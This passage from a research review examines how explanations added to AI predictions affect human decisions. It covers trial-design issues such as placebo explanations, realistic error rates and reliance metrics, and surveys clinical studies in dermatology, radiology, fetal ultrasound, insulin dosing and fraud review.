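An explanation is useful to the extent that people decide better with the prediction and explanation than with the prediction alone. A hospital that has installed the model will show the alert anyway, so it only has to decide whether to add the explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a trial that could not measure this difference. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthetists to judge the risk of low blood oxygen from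 recordings of past operations. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, but the trial did not test the predictions alone, so the predictions could account for the entire improvement.

The placebo arm is included because people may react to the mere presence of an explanation. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) describes experiments in which a sham AI system changed people's experience and decisions because they expected it to help. A list of reasons might have the same effect, or it might just make a nurse look at the chart longer.

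*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) re-analysed data from a study of fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The two intervals overlap. The real highlights were useful, but most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with what they revealed about the model.

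### Wrong predictions at a realistic rate

If every prediction in a trial is right, any explanation that makes people more compliant will look useful. For yes-or-no decisions, the dependence on the model's error rate is simple:

accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × O

Here p is the share of predictions that are right, F is the share of right predictions that people follow, and O is the share of wrong predictions that they override.

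Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. When the model also explained its advice, people followed right advice more often (74.6% instead of 69.9%) and overrode wrong advice about as often as they did without explanations (37.7% instead of 40.0%, a difference that could be chance). Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points, although they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

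The researchers also tested a display that added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data. It raised F from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered O from 41.9% to 35.8%. With 75% of the advice right, the formula gives an accuracy gain of about 2 points, which was too small for the study to establish. With 55% right, the gain would disappear. If only about one in five pieces of advice were right, as with the San Diego alert, the same changes in F and O would lower accuracy by almost 4 points.

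People would probably behave differently with a much weaker model. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people over-rely on highly accurate systems and under-rely on poor ones. So the calculation shows why the error rate matters, but finding out how people would behave requires a trial at the real rate.

Despite the car study's gain, even the most accurate of its four groups was right only 66.9% of the time, so every group would have done better by always following the advice. In that situation, almost anything that makes people follow the advice more often will raise accuracy.

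### Who judges first, and what people learn on the way

In many experiments, participants first judge a case alone, then see the model's output and give a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that researchers need the first answer to distinguish doctors who were influenced by the output from those who would have reached the same conclusion without it.

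Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the case and the advice together, without first asking people for their own judgement. People who give a first answer may anchor on it, staying close to it because they have committed to it, and many real decisions, including those of the San Diego nurses, do not include this step. An experiment that asked these nurses for their own judgement first would measure reliance more precisely but might underestimate how strongly the alert influences them at work. One solution is to ask for a first judgement in only some cases and check whether the explanation has the same effect in the rest.

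Anchoring is a particular concern when the same person sees the prediction and the explanation in stages. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, again after seeing the prediction, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose to 49.8% with the prediction and did not rise further with the explanation. The explanations may have been useless, or people may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already reconsidered. Showing one group only the prediction and another group the prediction with an explanation avoids this ambiguity.

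Repeated exposure can also distort results, because people get faster with practice and learn to ignore information that does not help. If everyone sees the placebo explanations last, the placebo may seem to waste less time than the real explanation simply because people have stopped reading. Researchers can prevent this by varying the order or giving each person only one kind of explanation. Feedback can also affect results, because it lets people learn when to doubt a model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) told participants after every decision whether they had been right, whereas a nurse may not find out for days whether a patient had sepsis.

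### Outcomes to record

Overall accuracy is necessary but can hide changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that makes ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong. A person who follows seven of them makes all ten decisions correctly if those are the seven right ones, but only four correctly if they include all three wrong ones. The rate at which people follow a model is therefore a poor measure of how well they decide, and researchers should report people's accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations.

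Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions by the language model GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The groups did not differ measurably in accuracy, but people who got neutral explanations followed the model more often than those who got the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance in the explanation groups was on wrong predictions.

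#### Appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance with two ratios, both of which require a first answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched from a wrong answer to the right one ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the model was right

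relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept a right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the model was wrong

Suppose that a doctor judges 100 patients and is right about 70 of them before seeing the model's output. The model is right about 80. The table compares what the doctor might do with and without an explanation:

| Before the final answer | Cases | Right in the end, prediction alone | Right in the end, with explanation |
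|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong, model right | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Doctor right, model wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Doctor and model both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 81 |

The explanation raises accuracy by two points. Relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 90%, but relative self-reliance falls from 70% to 30%, so the doctor now abandons seven right answers to follow the model instead of three. Whether this is an improvement depends on which errors do more harm.

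Real explanations can produce the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions did, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with ranges of 0.3% to 32.9% for the increase and 1.0% to 24.6% for the decrease.

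Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the model initially agree from the two ratios, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. But an explanation could also help in these cases. For instance, a doctor might reconsider a diagnosis after seeing that the model reached the same one for an absurd reason. A trial should report overall accuracy alongside the ratios, because it would capture this benefit.

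#### Weight of advice

When people estimate a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved them. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives the usual formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, the model puts it at 60%, and the doctor then settles on 30%, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the doctor's first estimate already equals the advice.

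When a person receives advice from two sources, a single fraction cannot show which source changed their judgement. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters saw recommendations from a company's AI and from a personal one. The researchers fitted a weight of 0.37 to the company's AI and 0.28 to the personal AI, which left 0.35 for the forecaster's own first judgement.

Giving advice a high weight is good only if the advice is better than the doctor's first estimate. An explanation that raised the weight from 0.25 to 0.75 for both good and bad advice would have made the doctor follow advice more without getting better at telling which advice was good. Researchers should therefore average the weight separately for good and bad advice.

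#### Confidence and time

People should be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, because a doctor who is confidently wrong has little reason to order another test. Marusich and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 after each decision, and found that the explanations did not substantially change how closely confidence tracked accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by contrast, average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after people saw the explanation, while their accuracy stayed the same.

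On a busy ward, slower decisions are a drawback in themselves, and researchers have to decide when to start timing them. Marusich and colleagues displayed their explanations word by word and started timing only when the text was complete, so their figures leave out much of the reading time. Even so, decisions took longest with the extremely persuasive explanations. For an alert, timing should start when it appears on the screen.

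### Trust, satisfaction and stated helpfulness

Questionnaires are much easier to run than trials that score decisions, but they measure attitudes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. Reliance is what a person does in a given case, and it depends on perceived risk and self-confidence as well as trust.

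*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a model appropriately. A person can report high trust in a system because it usually agrees with them, whether or not it is right. A clinician who calls an explanation helpful may only be rating how plausible it sounds.

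Ratings are still useful because staff will stop reading an explanation that irritates them. Interviews can reveal why a display failed. But if a trial records only ratings, researchers cannot tell whether an explanation helps people catch errors or makes them comfortable with them.

### How much could an explanation help?

If a trial finds no benefit, the explanation may have been poor, or the task may have left no room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to separate these possibilities.

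They describe a task by the actions available, the unknown state of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility, which is a score for each combination of action and state. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | ε | ε |

The value ε lies between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is q, the expected utility is q with a biopsy and ε without one, so the best rule is to biopsy when q is greater than ε. The table is simplified, since leaving a sick patient untested scores the same as sparing a healthy one an unnecessary procedure.

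The framework compares real people with an ideal reasoner who knows how all the available information relates to the disease and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose ε is 0.5 and 40% of patients have the disease. An ideal reasoner who knows only this base rate never performs a biopsy and scores 0.5. Suppose an X-ray then divides the patients into two equal groups, in which 70% and 10% have the disease. The reasoner now performs biopsies only in the first group, and averages 0.7 there and 0.5 in the second. The overall score is 0.6, so the X-ray is worth 0.1.

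#### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities on this scale:

- The theoretic value is the ideal reasoner's score with the case information minus the score with the base rate alone. It is 0.1 in the example.
- The human-complementary value is what the case information adds for an ideal reasoner who already knows what people decided without the explanation. It is small if people already use nearly all the relevant information.
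- The behavioural value is the difference in average utility between people who get the explanation and people who get everything except the explanation. This is usefulness as a trial would measure it.

The "theoretic value of explanation" measures how much anyone could gain by using the details of each case well. The name is somewhat misleading, because the quantity does not depend on any explanation. If the value is close to zero, the task is poorly suited to testing explanations.

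#### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. In symbols, with x for the inputs, ŷ for the prediction, z for the explanation, s for the true state and R for the ideal reasoner's expected score:

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as good as another. The idea is that z is a function of x and ŷ, so anyone who has those two already has everything that z contains. The probability of disease given x, ŷ and z therefore equals the probability given x and ŷ, so the best action stays the same.

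An ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs also gains nothing from the prediction ŷ. The result therefore does not justify removing explanations while keeping predictions. It also does not show that explanations are useless, because the same reasoning applies to predictions, which clearly help real people.

Explanations of this kind can help only by making up for limits in how people use information. Guo and colleagues describe two such limits. Some people cannot extract all the information in the inputs. For example, a nurse may overlook a rising lactate value among 40 results, and an attribution that lists it first would help the nurse find it. Other people understand the evidence but choose badly, perhaps because they are rushed. They might judge whether the prediction is right by checking whether the highlighted findings fit their own understanding of the disease. This check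 works only if predictions with plausible explanations are more likely to be correct.

Someone with no relevant knowledge cannot use a list of inputs in either way. They need direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often do not count such statements of uncertainty as explanations.

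#### The chest X-ray estimates

Guo and colleagues estimated these values from a public collection of chest X-rays and hospital records. The state was whether a patient's blood tests indicated cardiac dysfunction, and ε was 0.5. Because every X-ray is unique, the ideal reasoner could have memorised each patient's outcome and achieved a meaningless perfect score. To prevent this, they first grouped similar X-rays.

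The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the score from the base rate alone, so there was room for explanations to help. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the human decisions reflected little of the useful information. But the researchers derived these decisions by applying rules to radiologists' written reports, not by observing doctors making this choice.

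The researchers then asked how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each explanation without seeing the X-ray. Showing a similar case was more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all the explanations contained far less information than the X-rays. They also added little to the human decisions. Any large benefit would have to come from helping doctors see more in the image. No doctors took part, so we don't know whether the explanations would improve their decisions. A future trial could use the estimates to judge the size of any improvement. A gain of 0.02, for example, would be about a sixth of the largest gain possible.

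Hullman recommends calculating the theoretic and human-complementary values of an explanation before recruiting anyone for a trial. The re-analysis of older studies supports this advice. In one experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people already knew, and their measured effects on accuracy were between −2 and +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted this result by doing the calculation first.

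Measuring whether people decide better depends on choosing the right utility. A loan officer who learns that a model refused a loan because of the applicant's neighbourhood might rightly approve it, even if the approval counts as a mistake under a score based only on repayment. Hullman agrees that a fuller account would cover explanations that help when researchers have misspecified the decision problem.

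### A realistic task overturns an earlier result

Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud-detection experiment shows how much the details of the task can matter. An online retailer uses a model to score the risk that a purchase is fraudulent. Its software approves low-risk purchases and declines high-risk ones, and human analysts review those in between. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues had three of these analysts review real purchases and reported that explanations made their decisions more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, new purchases and conditions closer to their daily work:

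| | 2021 experiment | New experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent purchases | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main outcome | Accuracy and related measures | Share of possible revenue lost |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
| Purchases per arm | 200 or 300 | 500 |

The revenue measure assigns a different cost to each type of error. With the values the researchers chose, declining a legitimate purchase of $100 costs $80, because the customer may pay another way but may also never return. Approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 costs $300, which includes the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. Ordinary accuracy treats the two errors as equal and ignores the size of the purchase.

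| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 s |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 s |
| With TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter, another attribution method | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 s |
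| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 s |

The model's score raised accuracy and saved almost 30 seconds per purchase but did not measurably reduce lost revenue. Adding explanations improved neither accuracy nor revenue, and two of the three methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest loss of revenue. These two differences may be due to chance, but they show that which method looks best could depend on the outcome measured.

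However, analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with the real explanations than with the score alone. They rated the quality of the information in the placebo arms very low, lower than in the arm with purchase data only, yet they decided about as well with the placebos as in the other arms. The real explanations would have looked successful in a study that used only questionnaires.

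The low marks also show a weakness in the placebos. One listed details such as the seconds in the time of purchase, which a professional would recognise as nonsense. A more convincing placebo might show the explanation for a different purchase with a similar score, much as Mayne and colleagues replaced a language model's explanation with another model's.

The experiment does not show why the earlier benefit disappeared, because the researchers changed several conditions at once. The new outcome measure cannot be the whole reason, since explanations did not improve ordinary accuracy this time either. The study could also have missed a modest effect, as 500 purchases at a fraud rate of 15% include only about 75 frauds. The arms ran in a fixed order, with the purchase data first and the placebos last, so practice may explain part of the time saved with the model's score. Amarasinghe and colleagues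 acknowledge that by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also wanted the screen to save them time by using the explanation to direct them to the relevant data. Guo and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this kind of help.

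## What experiments with clinicians have found

Adding an explanation to a prediction made clinicians more accurate in some experiments and had no measurable effect in others. In a few, it made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Most samples were small. When researchers assessed the explanations at all, they usually checked whether the medical content was correct, not whether the explanations described how the model made its predictions.

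### Gains for dermatologists and radiologists

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to each diagnose 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half ordinary moles. The dermatologists first saw a classifier's diagnosis alone. They later saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation that named a feature dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles and marked where it appeared. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

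This gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, the rise from 84.0% to 86.3% could have been chance. Everyone had also already diagnosed the images before seeing the explanations. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence from radiology that doctors remember such images poorly, but no group looked at the images twice without explanations, so the effect of a second look is unknown.

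The dermatologists may also have gained by following the classifier slightly more often. In the 753 diagnoses per phase that had eye-tracking data, they agreed with it 644 times when they saw the prediction alone and 658 times when they also saw the explanation. The classifier's balanced accuracy on the collection that supplied the images was 86.5%, higher than the dermatologists' in either phase.

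The study's results include no test of faithfulness. The network learned to name features from dermatologists' annotations, and it outputs the feature and the diagnosis separately. A named feature can therefore be present in the image without having affected the diagnosis.

In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, similar explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust, but according to Chanda and colleagues the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant. The earlier system displayed every feature the classifier predicted, including doubtful ones, while the newer system displayed only the one it was most confident about. Chanda and colleagues suspect the longer display confused people. But the newer classifier was also more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for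 every image, so the shorter display may not explain the difference in results.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain among radiologists. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave each one 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short patient history and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words. One group worked alone. Each of the other three saw output from the language model GPT-4 in a different format: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

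The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group that worked alone. It was also 9.7 points more accurate than the group with the list and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the brief answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The format affected GPT-4's own accuracy as well as how radiologists responded to it:

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Right diagnoses they followed | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
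|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was medically correct.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the brief answer. They followed correct diagnoses more often than the brief-answer group, but they also received one more correct diagnosis in the 20 cases, because GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step.

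Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of format from that of GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on these cases was 94% with the reasoning, 90% with the brief answer and 96% with the list. The percentages are consistent with a subset of eight cases, too few to rule out a benefit, and the researchers note that this selection leaves out cases in which the advice made a larger difference. Still, the list did best in these cases and worst overall, which suggests that much of the difference between formats came from how good GPT-4's answers were.

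A hospital that uses GPT-4 might reasonably ask it for step-by-step reasoning, whatever caused the improvement. The study is weaker evidence that showing the reasoning helps when the diagnosis stays the same. Even the brief answer averaged 63 words and sometimes paraphrased the case, so the group that saw it still got some explanation. The researchers assessed whether the explanations were medically correct but reported no test of whether GPT-4's diagnosis depended on the reasoning it gave.

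### Little or no added gain

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The task was unfamiliar because sonographers normally work out fetal age from measurements. Each participant estimated ages from 65 images alone, then again with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages.

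The participants' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by adopting every estimate. Spitzer and colleagues likewise report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. A meta-analysis of experiments in many fields by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

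Individual participants in Nicolson and colleagues' study differed widely from the average. With explanations, six people's errors fell, by up to 7.1 days, and four people's rose, by up to 4.6 days. One person's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. People who said the explanations had helped them tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age, clinical experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit.

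Some of this variation might have appeared without explanations, because people's errors change from one attempt to the next. The study shows that an average can hide large individual changes, but no group repeated the task with only the model's estimate, so we can't tell how many of those changes the explanations caused.

Nicolson and colleagues simplified the model, a part-prototype network, so that the four displayed comparisons with patches of training images accounted for 80% of its calculation on average, up from 42%. The other experiments described here don't report how much of the model's arithmetic users could see. The network may still have matched patches for different reasons than a sonographer would, a weakness Hoffmann and colleagues exposed in such networks. The comparisons puzzled several participants, and one complained that the highlighted areas often bore no relation to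 the test image.

Heatmaps added little to neurosurgeons' accuracy in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made in response to the heatmaps were incorrect. The review mentions no test of whether these heatmaps were faithful.

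The review also covers one of the few studies conducted during routine care. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. An explanation is unlikely to improve decisions if doctors disregard the prediction it accompanies. Another prospective study, at three centres, did report better diagnoses, so the emergency department's result may not apply elsewhere.

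Some experiments use tasks so easy that explanations can hardly improve accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung diseases with a conversational AI that explained its suggestions as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, though flowcharts took the longest to use and doctors trusted highlighted text the most. But participants chose from only three possible diagnoses and were right 97.5% of the time with a reliable system and 95.5% with a less reliable one, so a better format could have prevented very few errors. Every participant also received some explanation, so the study cannot measure whether explanations are useful.

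### When the advice is wrong

An explanation that makes advice more convincing does harm when the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

The lay people each judged whether skin lesions in 12 photographs were melanomas or ordinary moles, both with and without a classifier's prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants saw the prediction and the classifier's confidence, either alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, wrote the explanations for predictions made by the classifier, a separate model.

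According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the biomedical informatics department where the lead author works, the published study found that written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 points when it was wrong. Both effects were the largest of any format. The preprint's figures agree with these and also cover the other formats:

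| Added to the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall figure because the classifier was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised the figure by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a weaker classifier, written explanations would lower the overall figure once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 58%. The overall differences between formats were not statistically significant, but written explanations caused a significant extra loss when the AI was wrong.

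In one example of how the text misled people, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by describing the mole's irregular shape, colour and border as signs of cancer. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more hesitant text might have misled fewer people.

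Three dermatologists rated how accurately the explanations described the skin and how informative they were. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the explanations matched the classifier's computation, and GPT-4V had no access to that computation. Lay people relied on the written explanations even when the dermatologists had rated them poorly.

The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and the correct answer could be any of 34 conditions. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the published study, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and that written explanations helped them least. In the preprint, the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis improved by about 26 points with the prediction alone and by about 18 with the prediction and a written explanation.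 That difference could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the explanation runs from −20.7 to +4.4 points. But with written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than when they worked without AI.

Wrong AI predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, but another reason is that their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong suggestions seldom replaced a correct answer. The 320 medical students who did the same task are a better comparison because more of them were what the researchers call deferential. But the researchers counted people as deferential if they got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong, which could also happen to someone who did not recognise the disease. It is therefore unsurprising that deferential participants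 had also done worse before seeing the AI's advice.

Other studies suggest that faulty models can mislead clinicians too, even when explanations accompany the predictions. Healthcare Dive describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA*, in which hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points over working alone, and the model with image-based explanations raised it by 4.4 points. The researchers also used deliberately biased models to test whether explanations would help clinicians recognise the bias, and they concluded that explanations might not be enough to prevent harm. Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of antidepressant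 choice by Jacobs and colleagues, in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse.

#### Correct explanations of wrong answers

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, that was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers randomized the order of these four conditions.

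Written explanations on their own led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced this, and the combination was more useful than either form alone. A heatmap that highlights the wrong area may give readers a reason to doubt a fluent text, but the experiment does not establish how the two worked together.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Explanations helped when they were good for right suggestions and poor for wrong ones. A poor explanation of a right suggestion lowered participants' performance, and a good explanation of a wrong suggestion could mislead them. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and an explanation that the radiologists rated highly led participants to agree with the AI.

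A more medically accurate explanation is therefore not always better, because a correct description of an X-ray can accompany a wrong conclusion. Kayser and colleagues point out that clinical correctness differs from faithfulness. They trained their text generator on real radiology reports and gave it the predicted finding as an input, so Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible text applies to it.

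#### Shuffled explanations of insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors respond to the content of an explanation or just to its presence. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and a list of the factors behind it. At least a week passed between stages.

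The clinicians' doses differed from those chosen by three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without assistance, 1.01 units with the recommended dose and 0.89 units when an explanation was added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, although average confidence rose from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. The four clinicians with the least experience became significantly more accurate with both the recommendation and the explanation, while the accuracy of the four with more experience barely changed.

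For ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones by shuffling which contribution belonged to which factor. Experts checked that none of the resulting statements was medically plausible. The benefit, measured by a score that combined dose accuracy with confidence, shrank and sometimes became negative, especially for the less experienced clinicians, so the clinicians evidently paid attention to the content of the explanations.

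A shuffled list that contradicts medical knowledge is a weaker control than a placebo explanation that looks sensible. It can show that an implausible explanation does harm, but not whether clinicians would notice a plausible one that misdescribed the model. The comparison also involved only eight people, and a gain in confidence alone would count as partly beneficial on the benefit score.

He and colleagues had made the real explanations more plausible too, by building medical rules into the calculation of the attributions while leaving the dosing model unchanged. In one case, a patient's dose before lunch had dropped from 6 to 3 units and their blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose, and the rules changed the explanation to show it raising the dose. Specialists judged 74.3% of the adjusted items fully correct,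 compared with 52.5% of the originals. But the original item could have accurately described odd behavior by the model, and the study's results include no test of whether the adjusted attributions still matched what the model did.

### Which kinds of explanation did better

In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 34 of the 51 imaging studies explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, and the reviewers classified 23 of these (68%) as showing a positive effect. This is weaker evidence for the usefulness of explanations than it appears, because some of the studies compared AI with explanations to no AI at all. The positive results include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 points came with the prediction, before they saw a heatmap.

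The other outcomes in the review are mostly ratings, and these were more favourable:

| Outcome | Studies that explicitly measured it | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| They trusted the model or felt confident | 33 | 24 |
| They found the explanation practically useful | 22 | 20 |
| Their decisions improved | 34 | 23 |
| They resisted wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

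Six studies examined how clinicians handled wrong predictions. Two found that clinicians handled them worse when given explanations, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. The other two found that explanations helped, and both used explanations designed specifically to discourage people from accepting advice uncritically.

Feature attributions, usually heatmaps, were the most common type of explanation, appearing in 37 of the 51 studies. Clinicians often rated them well, but the more careful experiments found little improvement in decisions. In one, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer images and were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest display. In another, adding heatmaps to predictions did not improve the diagnoses of 16 orthopaedists.

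Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, which they left out of their count because its explanations were designed by hand instead of generated from a model. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Handmade heatmaps can't be used to study faithfulness, but they are useful evidence about the format, since no attribution method could have caused a failure.

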